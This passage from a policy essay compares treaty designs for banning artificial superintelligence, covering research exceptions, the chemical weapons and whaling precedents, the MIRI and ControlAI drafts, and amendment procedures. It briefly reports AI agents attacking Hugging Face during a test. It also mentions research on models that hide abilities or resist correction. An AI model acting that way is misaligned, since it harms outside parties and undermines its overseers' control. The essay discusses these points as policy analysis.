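Warren argued that a court should accept a temporary loss of freedom when the possible harm is total, and the argument for banning ASI research is similar. The outcome of his case shows that an idea is hard to keep secret once several people can work it out for themselves. Secrecy would probably be even harder in AI, because far more people can test a new training method than can build a hydrogen bomb. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure.

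### Scientific freedom and free speech

International law already protects research to some extent. In the 1966 covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, states promise to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". China and Britain are parties to the covenant; the United States signed but never ratified it. Governments may limit this freedom by law to promote the general welfare, and preventing human extinction would surely qualify. They would still have to show that a particular restriction served that purpose, which would be much easier for research on training ASI in secret than for research on theorem provers.

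The American constitution is a more serious obstacle. Its First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially reluctant to allow orders that block publication in advance. In a 2000 case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code. A researcher who put a new training algorithm online would have a strong argument that the First Amendment protected it, although that protection is not absolute.

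A treaty could not override the constitutional right to free speech, because the Supreme Court has held that treaties cannot authorise what the Constitution forbids. If American courts struck down a ban on publishing, the United States might then be in breach of the treaty. It could try to avoid this with a reservation, as it did when it ratified the 1966 covenant on civil and political rights. Other parties might object that publication in California would give the forbidden method to everyone.

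Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin by restricting the publication and funding of research. Funding is safer to start with, since the First Amendment does not require the US government to pay for AI research. But a ban on grants would not stop companies that pay for their own research.

Scher warns that officials could misuse compliance checks for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning governments could damage unrestricted work by applying the rules badly. That damage might extend to safety research. For example, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers developed a way of training AI on human preferences partly to make it follow people's wishes, and developers then used it to turn language models into popular chatbots. Article VIII might have restricted that research as a capability improvement, although the treaty is meant to gain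 time for safety work.

Scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to rules on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The rules barred some experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Scher and colleagues present this as evidence that researchers will restrain themselves when facing a new danger. But under Article VIII, many AI researchers would have to abandon their main line of work for decades, whereas the biologists gave up a few experiments while they worked out how to do the rest safely.

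All these objections are harder to answer while the boundary of the ban is vague. In an online discussion of the draft, one of its authors conceded that the team had no good answers about the details of Article VIII. A reader had proposed several tests. One would require developers to declare a specific task, such as predicting how proteins interact, and would reject a task as broad as predicting text. Another would ban any system that worked well when other researchers copied it into a different field.

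The copying test would have caught the Transformer, which its inventors first used for translation and others later applied to images and proteins. But it would have done so only after publication, when other researchers could already try the design elsewhere. To stop the next such discovery in time, a regulator would have to recognise its potential from a research plan. Scher considers requiring researchers to submit such plans in advance, but warns that predicting where research will lead is inherently difficult. Scher's 2026 paper deliberately leaves open which research a treaty should ban.

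## Exceptions and how they are kept from swallowing the ban

A strict ban would also stop work that most people want, such as medical AI and research on making AI safe. Drafters therefore add exceptions, and a government that wants to continue banned work will try to fit it into one of them.

An exception can be based on the purpose of the work, the quantity of a dangerous thing someone holds, or a named application, such as driving a car. A treaty can also let an authority license projects one at a time. Some treaties leave out a whole field, usually defence. An exception can also reserve the work for one institution. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international laboratory that would be the only one allowed to build advanced AI.

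| Exception | Who decides | Test | Reporting | Who must prove the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose: ordinary toxic chemicals | The state, though other parties can challenge it | Permitted use, with a matching type and quantity | Only for listed chemicals and some large plants | Mostly the accuser |
| Quantity: nerve agents for research | The treaty itself | At most one tonne per state | Yearly declarations and inspections, except for very small laboratories | The state that holds them |
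| National licence: scientific whaling | The whaling state | "For purposes of scientific research" | Permits and results go to the whaling commission | Disputed until 2014 |
| International licence: mid-sized training runs in the MIRI draft | American and Chinese inspectors | Approved techniques, plus the inspectors' judgement | All code and data, in advance | The developer |
| Application: narrow AI research in the MIRI draft | The technical body's research division | No advance in general abilities towards ASI | None | Not specified |
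| Institution: MAGIC | Member states, by treaty | Whether MAGIC is doing the work | Constant oversight of one site | MAGIC, before it builds stronger models |
| Field: national security in the Council of Europe's AI convention | Each state | A link to its security interests | None specific to the exclusion | Anyone who objects |

### The chemical weapons model

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most developed exceptions of any arms treaty. Industry needs many of the chemicals that armies have used as weapons. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths in the First World War, and factories now make plastics from it. Some inks contain thiodiglycol, which a chemist can also turn into mustard gas.

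Article II therefore defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Every toxic chemical counts as one, along with its precursors, unless someone intends it for "purposes not prohibited under this Convention" and the types and quantities fit those purposes. This rule is called the general purpose criterion. The convention permits four groups of purposes:

- industry, agriculture, research, medicine and other peaceful uses
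- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks
- military uses that do not rely on poisoning people, such as rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

Because the ban covers everything outside these purposes, it applies to chemicals that the drafters never listed. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the convention's lists. It still counted as a chemical weapon, and the parties added Novichoks to the strictest list the following year. Chlorine is still unlisted because cities use it to clean drinking water, but a chlorine bomb is illegal.

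The condition on types and quantities makes intentions easier to check. A water company doesn't need a special explanation for holding a few tonnes of chlorine, but an army unit holding the same amount packed in shells does. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar condition but sets no numerical limits.

For the most dangerous chemicals, the convention adds limits that apply regardless of intent. Schedule 1 lists agents with little or no peaceful use, including sarin, VX and ricin. A state may have them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in amounts it can justify. It may never hold more than one tonne of these agents in total, or acquire more than one tonne in a year.

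The convention also controls where people make these agents. Each state may have one small-scale facility, whose reaction vessels may hold at most 100 litres each. One other site may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes. Sites doing research, medical or pharmaceutical work may each make up to 10 kilograms a year with the state's approval. All these facilities must declare their work and accept inspections. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine does not have to declare anything, but this exemption does not cover protective work, presumably because defensive programmes look most like weapons programmes.

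A state that cheats within its one-tonne allowance gains little, because a tonne of nerve agent is far less than an army would need for a long war. But a tonne is still a lot. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with a few kilograms of impure sarin.

The permitted purposes have caused more trouble than the caps. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 of them died. Russia could describe this as law enforcement, which the convention does not define. The parties decided only in 2021, by a divided vote, that spraying such drugs as an aerosol was inconsistent with the exception.

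Drafters of an AI treaty could borrow the matching condition fairly directly. A hospital that says it needs a model to read X-rays has no obvious reason to train it on the whole internet with 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector could compare the training data and computation with the stated purpose without judging the hospital's honesty. The quantity caps are harder to adapt because anyone who holds one copy of a model can make a thousand more, which can't be done with a gram of sarin. Capping the number of copies would therefore achieve little, and the treaty would have to limit training and the chips that run the model instead.

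### Scientific whaling

An exception can work badly when the state that uses it also controls it, as the 1946 whaling convention shows. Under Article VIII, any government may permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers it "thinks fit". Whaling under such a permit is exempt from the rest of the convention. The government must report its permits to the International Whaling Commission, whose scientists can criticise but not refuse them. Article VIII also requires whalers to process the carcasses as far as practicable, which allows them to sell the meat.

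The exception became far more important after the commission halted commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Japan ended its commercial hunt in the Antarctic in 1987 and began a research hunt there the same year. Under that programme, it killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. The successor programme, JARPA II, had yearly targets of about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales.

Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, which ruled against Japan's JARPA II whaling programme in March 2014 by 12 votes to 4. The judges held that whether a hunt is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". They asked whether the programme involved scientific research, and then whether its design and conduct were reasonable for achieving its stated aims. They expected Japan to explain the objective basis for its permits rather than wait for Australia to prove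 bad faith.

JARPA II passed the first part of the test but failed the second. Japan had given little thought to non-lethal methods, and it had roughly doubled the minke target from the previous programme without a convincing scientific reason. Its whalers then killed far fewer whales than planned. They took only 103 minke whales in the 2012–13 season and never took any humpbacks, yet Japan did not revise the programme's aims. JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales by then, but Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales in total and did not address the programme's objectives.

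The court said that selling the meat did not by itself make the hunt unlawful, but that a state could not kill more whales than the research reasonably required in order to fund that research. This kind of test suits AI because it did not require the court to decide what Japanese officials wanted, and motives are just as hard to prove in AI. A court or inspector could ask whether a safety project needs a new model, why it needs one of that size, and what the project has published.

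The ruling came 27 years after the research hunt began, and it stopped lethal expeditions to the Antarctic for only one season. Japan then started a new programme with a yearly quota of 333 minke whales. It also changed its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about research on marine life. In 2019 it left the convention, stopped Antarctic whaling and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Whale populations could survive the long wait for a ruling, but a state that took even two years to build ASI under a research permit might finish before the court had heard the case.

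### Ocean fertilisation and permission in advance

In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol, a treaty against dumping waste at sea, adopted an amendment that requires an assessment before ocean fertilisation work starts. Ocean fertilisation means adding nutrients such as iron to seawater so that algae grow and absorb carbon dioxide. Supporters hope it will slow climate change, but the algae could also damage marine life. In 2012 a company had spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate off western Canada, hoping to revive salmon stocks and sell carbon credits.

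The amendment bans all ocean fertilisation except projects that a government has assessed as "legitimate scientific research". The applicant has to supply the evidence and obtain a permit first. Under an assessment framework the parties adopted in 2010, projects should be peer reviewed and nobody should profit directly from the experiment or its results. A similar rule against profit would have removed much of the reason to suspect Japan's research whaling.

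National governments still issue the permits, so a lenient one could approve a poor project, though it would have to assess the project against written criteria. The amendment has never been properly tested, because it needs acceptance by two-thirds of the protocol's parties to take effect, and by 2025 only a handful of more than fifty had accepted it.

### The carve-outs in the MIRI draft

Article IV(4) of the MIRI draft lets the treaty's technical body make exceptions to the training limits for "safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology" and other activities that its director-general considers safe. An exception can allow a training run above the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP under the body's oversight, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

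The United States and China can each veto an exception because they are the first members of the Executive Council that supervises the technical body. Neither could therefore exempt its own companies without the other's consent. The veto gives less protection if both want larger models, because they could approve each other's exceptions and states outside the council would have no vote.

The paragraph gives the director-general broad discretion. It sets no maximum size for an exempt run, no expiry date and no test of what counts as safe. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits the amount of nerve agent allowed even for approved research. An equivalent here would be a yearly ceiling on the total computation each state could use under exemptions.

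Limiting an exception to a named application is also weak protection if a general-purpose model can do the job. Waymo, for example, has built an experimental driving model on Google's Gemini, which also writes essays and computer code. A company could therefore describe training a model like Gemini as work on self-driving vehicles. The draft's research exception has the same problem. It covers work on "specific applications" that does not advance general abilities towards ASI, but its examples include scientific discovery, which can require almost every intellectual skill a person has.

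Under the draft, ordinary training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need a licence. Before the run begins, the state must submit all the training code, all the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The technical body's staff can refuse a run solely because they don't have enough access to the data, and they can pause training later if the model shows worrying abilities.

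The presumption of approval for carve-outs applies to the technical body, but the inspectors represent the United States and China. Read literally, the draft could let one inspector stop a medical project by refusing to sign, even if the project had the body's presumed approval. The draft should specify whether the presumption also binds the inspectors.

Military computing is not exempt from the training limits. Scher and colleagues expect armed forces and intelligence agencies to resist monitoring of their data centres, so Article VII allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance that the chips are not doing forbidden work, the owner must switch them off. Scher and colleagues admit that treating sites differently may look unfair, but it is still much safer than leaving military data centres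 out of the treaty.

### Good intentions under the British and American bills

ControlAI's bill goes furthest in refusing exceptions. Under section 7(3), a person charged with intentionally developing or facilitating ASI cannot escape conviction by showing that the work was meant "to produce benefits of any kind", even a cure for cancer. Following a voluntary safety code is no defence either.

Section 7(3) does not apply to the separate offence of reckless development. For that offence, a court must consider the developer's extra precautions, but only those meant to prevent an ASI from coming into existence, not those meant to manage its risks. If a laboratory built an excellent containment system and then trained a dangerous model inside it, the court would not count the containment in the laboratory's favour when deciding guilt, although a judge could consider it when choosing a sentence.

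Section 22 gives individuals a narrow defence. They must show that they did not intend to take part in forbidden activities, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The defence might cover a cleaner at a data centre, but it could not cover a safety researcher who knew what the project was building.

The bill does not expressly exempt government safety testing from its ban on operating an ASI. The ban binds the Crown, but section 25 lets government inspectors operate and test any AI system, so the two provisions conflict. A court would probably read section 25 as authorising the inspection, but a sentence exempting authorised testing would remove the doubt.

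In the United States, the one-page summary of Sanders and Casar's bill lists no exceptions to the ban on superintelligence. The bill would also pause other advanced AI, then replace the pause with government review of models, which would work much like licensing. Miotti says that ControlAI's own draft for Congress would let defence work on other kinds of AI continue. That wording limits the ban's scope, and does not suggest that the Pentagon could build a superintelligence.

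### One laboratory for the whole world

In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed that a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) be the only institution allowed to train advanced AI. Everyone else would face a moratorium on training runs above a set size, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Member states would make cloud-computing companies block larger runs. Someone inspecting a run outside MAGIC would only have to establish its size, because no outside developer could claim an exception for good purposes.

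The proposal calls a model "unbounded" if nobody can be certain of its limits. MAGIC's main task would be to replace such models with safer designs. It would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, which was already above the cap for everyone else. It would try to match their abilities with systems it could prove safe, and only then build slightly stronger ones. If it could not prove a system safe, it would stop and wait for a scientific breakthrough.

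Much therefore depends on what counts as proof. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence so far for the safer designs they have in mind. After years of work, MAGIC's scientists might persuade themselves that a weak proof was good enough. An outside body with the power to refuse the next step would be a better judge than the laboratory.

Security is also hard to reconcile with the proposal's promise to share the benefits with every member. The laboratory would be cut off from the internet, its scientists would work in separate compartments, and non-compete clauses would stop them from joining similar projects later. But if MAGIC shared a way to get the same ability from a smaller model, others could apply the method to the largest existing models and make them much more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore have MAGIC vet its research before sharing it, even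 with scientists from member states.

The proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) acknowledges that giving MAGIC a monopoly could slow safety research, since many independent groups would probably try more ideas. One alternative it offers is a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories. Another is to leave some safety work outside MAGIC, including research on how models work internally and on mathematical proofs of their limits.

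The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or controlled all potentially dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union objected, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were in place, and the plan failed. MAGIC's founders would face a comparable dispute over who gives up its most capable models first. The proposal does not address whether the moratorium is politically feasible.

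### How the Council of Europe left out security and research

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has negotiated a general AI treaty. The treaty does not ban ASI, but its drafts show how exclusions can grow during negotiations. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) excluded only AI used for national defence. It expressly covered research and would have banned some practices outright, including certain kinds of social scoring.

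The organisation's founding statute of 1949 excludes national defence from its scope, so the treaty's exclusion for defence had little to do with AI. The statute does not exclude national security or research, so governments had to negotiate how the treaty would treat them. Whittaker's *An international AI Treaty?* describes a later draft that still contained several options for the treatment of research, national security and defence.

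By March 2024 the negotiators had settled on exclusions for national security, defence, and research and development. Under Article 3 of the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), a state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. These activities should still respect international law, but the draft creates no procedure for checking a state's claim that security is at stake. The convention does not cover defence. It also excludes research and development until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The negotiators had also dropped the list of banned practices, and states only had to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses.

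The Council of Europe adopted the convention with these exclusions in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and it had not received them by the end of 2025.

The exclusions are easier to defend in a human rights treaty, which mostly concerns systems that governments and companies use on people. In a ban on ASI, they would let a company legally train a superintelligence as long as it did not release it, and a government could do the same by calling the project a security programme. The condition on testing might cover some cases. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a lawyer could argue that such a test threatened the privacy of Hugging Face's users. But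 a lawyer could make this argument only if the testing was dangerous, and by then the model would exist.

### An exception for safety research

Safety researchers have the strongest claim to an exception because the ban is meant to give them time. Some dangerous behaviour may also be found only in capable models, so researchers limited to much weaker systems might not have seen the kind of cooperation that helped the agents break into Hugging Face.

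However, most safety research would not need an exception to the training cap. Under the MIRI draft, researchers could study how existing models work and test them for deception without training anything, even if those models are far above the cap. The draft's post-training limit, which 1,000 H100s would take about 28 hours to reach, would also allow many experiments on whether a model hides abilities or resists correction.

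The difficult case is a project that needs a model stronger than any that exists. Suppose a laboratory has a method for supervising AI that works well on current models, and wants to train a much larger model to test whether the method still works. The result would be valuable, since a method that fails on stronger models could give false confidence. But the laboratory would be doing what the treaty forbids, and its good intentions would not make the new model safer.

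Scher and colleagues discuss a more ambitious version, in which developers build an early AGI and have it do the safety research. They accept that this might work, but call it an irresponsible gamble. An early AGI might not be able to solve the problem quickly, and a stronger one would be more dangerous to build. Researchers would also have to make the AGI trustworthy first, or find a way to get useful work from an untrustworthy one.

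The British bill would probably make the laboratory's project a crime if it was designed to improve a precursor skill such as hacking. The MIRI draft would let the director-general approve it at any size, subject to the American and Chinese vetoes. Neither seems right, because the bill could send a researcher to prison for work that might later prove necessary, and the draft has no written standard for deciding when the work is necessary.

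A better exception could combine rules from the older treaties. As with ocean fertilisation, the laboratory would need permission in advance and could not profit from the result. A company that sold access to its "research" model would have the same incentive as whalers who sold the meat. As the judges did with Japan in the whaling case, the treaty would ask whether existing models could answer the laboratory's question and whether a smaller run would do, and the laboratory would have to show that neither was possible. The treaty would also cap the size of each run and the total for each state. Outside inspectors could stop training, and the laboratory would have to destroy the model or keep it under seal afterwards.

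These rules would deal with most false claims of safety research, but an honest experiment could still be dangerous. Chemists know roughly how many people 100 grams of sarin could kill, so negotiators could choose an amount small enough to limit the damage from an accident. Nobody can yet say how far above the cap a training run could go before it produced an ASI. Until someone can, the exception should cover work on existing models and exclude training stronger ones, even though some useful safety research would have to wait.

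## How chapters, annexes and delegated powers shape the ban

An exception for safety research can have different effects depending on where it appears in a treaty, even if its wording stays the same. Its position influences who has to prove that it applies, how easily states can change it, and whether it also suspends rules elsewhere in the treaty that the negotiators never meant to relax.

### The parts of a prohibition treaty

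Most prohibition treaties open with a preamble that gives the reasons for the ban. A preamble creates no duties, but the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes it part of the context for interpreting the rest of the treaty. The preamble to the MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, calls for preventing ASI "under present conditions", a limit that does not appear in Article I. A government that thought safety research had transformed those conditions could cite the preamble to argue that the ban had lapsed. The argument would probably fail because Article I states the ban so plainly, but deleting "under present conditions" from the preamble would rule it out.

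Definitions and the core ban come next, in either order. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) defines its terms in Article 1 and sets its limits in Article 2, while the MIRI draft puts the core ban before the definitions. A definition applies wherever the treaty uses the term, so a small change to a definition can affect many articles.

After the article stating the ban, a treaty usually lists permitted activities, creates institutions and provides for verification. Treaties normally set out the powers of the conference of the parties, the meeting at which all member states take decisions. The Institut de Droit International's *Statute and Functions of the Conference of the Parties to a Treaty* (2023) points out that some treaties leave those powers open. For example, the London Convention on dumping at sea lets its parties consider "any additional action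 that may be required". In the verification articles, each state consents to inspections in advance, so inspectors do not have to negotiate every visit.

The final clauses cover joining, amendment, withdrawal and language. Miotti's 2023 draft makes six language versions equally authentic, so a dispute over "develop" could depend on the Chinese or Russian word. The MIRI draft has no language clause, although it needs both the United States and China to join.

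### One exception in four places

Suppose a treaty contains the sentence "Each Party shall prohibit the development of unbounded strong AI", and the negotiators agree to exempt safety research in licensed laboratories. They could put the exemption in any of four places.

| Place | Wording | Who would probably have to prove the case | How states would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Unbounded strong AI" means strong AI without enforced limits, other than a system built for safety research in a licensed laboratory. | The accuser | Full amendment |
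| Ban | Each Party shall prohibit the development of unbounded strong AI, other than for safety research in a licensed laboratory. | Open to dispute | Full amendment |
| Separate chapter | Except as provided in Chapter IV, each Party shall prohibit the development of unbounded strong AI. | The state relying on the exception | Full amendment |
| Annex | Each Party shall prohibit the development of unbounded strong AI, except for the activities listed in Annex B. | The state relying on the exception | A simpler procedure, if the treaty has one |

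An exemption is riskiest in a definition, because it then affects every article that uses the defined term. Suppose a licensed French laboratory builds an exempt system for research, and the government later sells it to an ally. If the exemption is in the definition, the system does not count as "unbounded strong AI". Articles that require states to report such systems, guard them or keep them within their borders would not apply, and the sale would be legal. If the exemption is in the ban, the treaty permits only the development of the system, and all the other articles still cover it.

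Where the exemption appears also affects the burden of proof. A state that alleges a breach generally has to prove it. If the exemption is part of the definition, the accuser would have to show that the French system was not built for research, because a research system would fall outside the ban. An exemption in a separate chapter looks more like a defence, so France would have to show that it had met the conditions. Judges at the World Trade Organization draw roughly this distinction. A country that relies on the general exceptions to the trade rules must prove that it qualifies, but the complainant has the burden when a provision only limits the scope of another rule.

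No general rule requires courts to read exceptions narrowly, though lawyers sometimes argue that they should. In the case about Japan's research whaling, the International Court of Justice said that neither a restrictive nor an expansive reading of the exception was justified. A provision's opening words matter more. "Except as provided in Chapter IV" lifts the ban only as far as the chapter allows. The whaling convention's research article instead begins "Notwithstanding anything contained in this Convention", which gave it priority over the convention's other rules.

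The main advantage of an annex is that states can amend it quickly. They could remove an exemption that someone was abusing, but the same speed would let them add "commercial services" to the list of exemptions. A sensible compromise would put exemptions and their conditions in a chapter and only figures, such as the size of the largest permitted training run, in an annex.

Drafters can also settle the burden of proof by stating a presumption. Article VI of the MIRI draft presumes approval for sales of AI chips between parties and denial for sales to anyone else. Sales of chip-making equipment between parties have no presumption of approval and need both the United States and China to agree. Article VIII is less clear about who bears the burden. It places the exclusion for application-specific research inside its description of restricted research, which suggests that someone accusing a medical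 project, for example, would have to show that it was advancing general abilities.

### Updating the rules without a new treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention has separate procedures for changing its main text and its technical details. Under Article XV, an amendment needs a special conference, votes in favour from a majority of all parties, and no votes against. It takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified it. A single government can therefore block any amendment.

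Administrative and technical changes to the annexes are easier to make. The convention's Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If it supports a change, the change passes unless a party objects within another 90 days. It then binds every party, normally after 180 days. If a party objects, the proposal goes to the full conference, which can approve it by a two-thirds vote. All changes to the lists of chemicals use this procedure. The convention excludes certain provisions from it, including the annex rules on challenge inspections, so nobody can weaken those inspections by calling the change technical.

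Even the easier procedure takes about a year when nobody objects. The additions of Novichok agents took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack in Salisbury. If AI algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's Anson Ho suggests, the computation needed for a given ability would fall more than a hundredfold over those two-plus years.

The Montreal Protocol allows a majority to tighten limits for everyone. The original text of *Article 2*, published by the UN Environment Programme, required states to halve their consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the late 1990s. It also let the parties make "adjustments" to these cuts. If they could not reach consensus, they could adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote, provided the states in favour accounted for at least half of total consumption. The adjustment bound every party six months after its official circulation,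 without ratification.

In 1990 the parties agreed to replace the consumption test with a requirement for majorities among both the developing countries and the rest, as UNEP's text of the amendment shows. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments adopted at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. Those agreed in Copenhagen in November 1992 brought the end of most production in industrialised countries forward to 1996. They bound all parties, as the UN's *Montreal Protocol Handbook* explains, and took effect in September 1993.

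This procedure would suit a cap on training computation, because the cap is also a number attached to something the treaty already controls. It would not help with an unforeseen kind of AI. When the parties to the ozone treaty wanted to control hydrofluorocarbons in 2016, they needed a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The United States ratified it in 2022.

Another option is a framework treaty with separate protocols, like the 1985 ozone convention. Scher and colleagues expect that several agreements would cover different parts of their draft, as happened with nuclear weapons. States could promise not to build ASI while still negotiating over chips. However, a state might accept that promise and refuse the protocol that lets others verify it. The UN convention on certain conventional weapons, which includes the laser protocol, partly avoids this by requiring each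 state to accept at least two of its protocols. An AI framework could make the protocol on computation compulsory.

### Who can change the rules in the MIRI draft

Under Article III of the November 2025 draft, the US-China Executive Council appoints the technical body's director-general to a four-year term, renewable once, and can dismiss them. The council decides by consensus, and each country can veto anything the technical body does, not only exceptions. Other states may join the council's discussions by invitation.

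The technical body tests newly trained models to see whether the limits need revising. Under Article XIV, it can then change definitions and methods, and a change apparently stands unless the United States or China vetoes it. Article III also lets the director-general make changes immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. These can cover the training thresholds, the size of unmonitored chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research. They last thirty days, after which the council must approve them.

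Suppose a laboratory discovers how to train models with a tenth of the computation. The director-general could cut the training cap to a tenth of its level the same day. If the two governments then disagreed or failed to decide, the old cap would return after 30 days, and training runs banned under the lower cap would become legal again. The draft does not specify whether the director-general could then issue the same change again. A safer rule would keep an emergency reduction in force until both governments agreed to lift it, but both might reject a treaty that gave so much power to one official backed by the other government.

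The draft's provisions on changes do not fit together perfectly:

- Article XIV counts any revision of the main articles as an amendment, but the training thresholds are in Article II and Article IV lets the technical body change them. Moving the numbers to an annex would remove the conflict, and Scher and colleagues say they kept them in the text only to make it concrete.
- Article VIII lets the technical body redefine restricted research through the process in Article III. But Article III leaves Article VIII out of its list of provisions open to ordinary technical changes. A government that disliked a new restriction could argue that it needed an amendment.
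- MIRI's summary says that the body may update "most" definitions, but the draft does not identify the others. It could protect the definition of ASI by name, as the chemical convention does for challenge inspections.

The council can amend the main text by itself. It must send each proposal to every party with an explanation, but the amendment takes effect without ratification as soon as the United States and China agree. Other parties can only make recommendations. They may attend a review conference every three years, but the draft gives the conference no power to change anything.

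The version on the book's website, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would give other states much more influence. Its council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and would decide by majority without vetoes. The quorum would be ten, so six votes could change a training limit over American and Chinese objections. A conference of all parties would adopt and revise the annexes on the council's recommendation. Changes to the main text would need every party's acceptance, but the same article says that a change recommended by the council passes if no state rejects it within 90 days, so it is unclear whether silence would count as acceptance.

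Scher and colleagues say the newer arrangement reflects the two countries' dominance in AI and the need for speed, since fewer governments have to agree. They also argue that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. That protection is weak when consensus involves only two governments, because their AI industries might put pressure on both at the same time.

### The review clause in the 2023 draft

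Miotti's draft has no working method for lowering its thresholds. Article III provides for a yearly meeting to review the cap, but it includes no voting rule and no explicit power for the meeting to change the cap. Article VI would make a future international agency responsible for adjusting the thresholds. The agency could also lift the cap if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and ASI safely. But the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create that agency.

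The draft has no amendment article either, so under the Vienna Convention's default rule, an amendment would bind only the states that accept it. If forty parties lowered the cap and five refused, the five could keep training at the old level.

The parties might try to avoid this by treating a lower cap as an agreed interpretation of the existing treaty. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, stresses that such an interpretation depends on the parties' agreement, so the five could still refuse. A voting rule like the one for ozone adjustments would solve most of the problem.

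| Text | Who can change a technical limit | Who can change the main text |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | All parties by silence, or two-thirds of those voting | A majority of all parties, with none against |
| Montreal Protocol | Two-thirds of those voting, with majorities of both developing and other countries | Two-thirds of those voting, but only for states that ratify |
| Website version of the MIRI draft | A majority of council members voting | All parties |
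| November 2025 MIRI draft | The technical body, unless the United States or China vetoes | The United States and China |
| Miotti's draft | Not specified until an agency exists | Not specified |

### Bound by rules they never accepted

Many governments would object to joining a treaty that others could rewrite. If India's parliament approved the MIRI draft, the United States and China could later halve the number of chips an Indian university could keep unmonitored. They could also amend the articles on inspections or military action without India's vote. India could withdraw, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters.

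Older treaties gave founders special powers without going this far. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere lets a majority of parties amend it for everyone, but only if that majority includes all the original parties, which were the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union (Hansard, 1963). Other states called a conference in 1991 to extend the ban to underground tests, but American and British opposition stopped them. The founders could therefore block a change that most parties wanted, but could not impose one by themselves.

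National courts may also refuse to enforce decisions made by a treaty's parties. The Montreal Protocol's parties had limited exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide, but in 2006 an American appeals court held that their decision was not law that American courts could enforce. This was partly because giving an international body the power to make such law would raise constitutional problems. Congress can reduce this difficulty by legislating in advance. For example, the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its phase-out schedule if the protocol's schedule becomes stricter.

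Some treaties let a state opt out of new rules. In the negotiations for a treaty on plastic pollution, Bangladesh proposed that a new annex bind every party after twelve months, except those that gave notice that they could not accept it. This respects consent, but it would be a poor way to lower an AI cap, since the state most likely to opt out is the one that wants to train a larger model. A similar worry influenced the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, whose amendments bind all parties to avoid a "two-tiered" regime, according to an analysis hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. In return, any party can block an amendment by voting against it.

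The main reply is that a fixed text would soon be obsolete. *Treaty amendment procedures*, a survey of environmental agreements, notes that many scholars consider adaptability essential where scientific knowledge advances quickly, and AI changes faster than the atmosphere. States have never amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty. That has been tolerable partly because a nuclear warhead is still recognisable after fifty years, but an AI cap could become useless in two. A state that ratifies a treaty also consents to its adjustment procedure, even if it later dislikes a result.

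This reply justifies changing numerical thresholds quickly, but not letting two states rewrite the articles. The council could keep its emergency power over thresholds, with a limit on how far it could move them before a wider vote. Amendments to the main text could follow the 1963 model, under which Washington and Beijing would keep their vetoes but would also need the support of a majority of the other parties. For ordinary threshold changes, drafters could adapt the ozone treaty's original rule and require support from states that together hold most of the world's AI chips. The two leading countries would still have great influence, but it would shrink if their share of the chips fell.

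## Checking that banned work is not being done

The United States and China would each have to stop work that the other might secretly continue, so neither is likely to accept a ban it cannot check. Chips are easier to check on than research. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts around the clock, and nearly all such chips come from a few factories. Developing a new training method may take only a handful of people and some ordinary computers.

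### Tracking the chips

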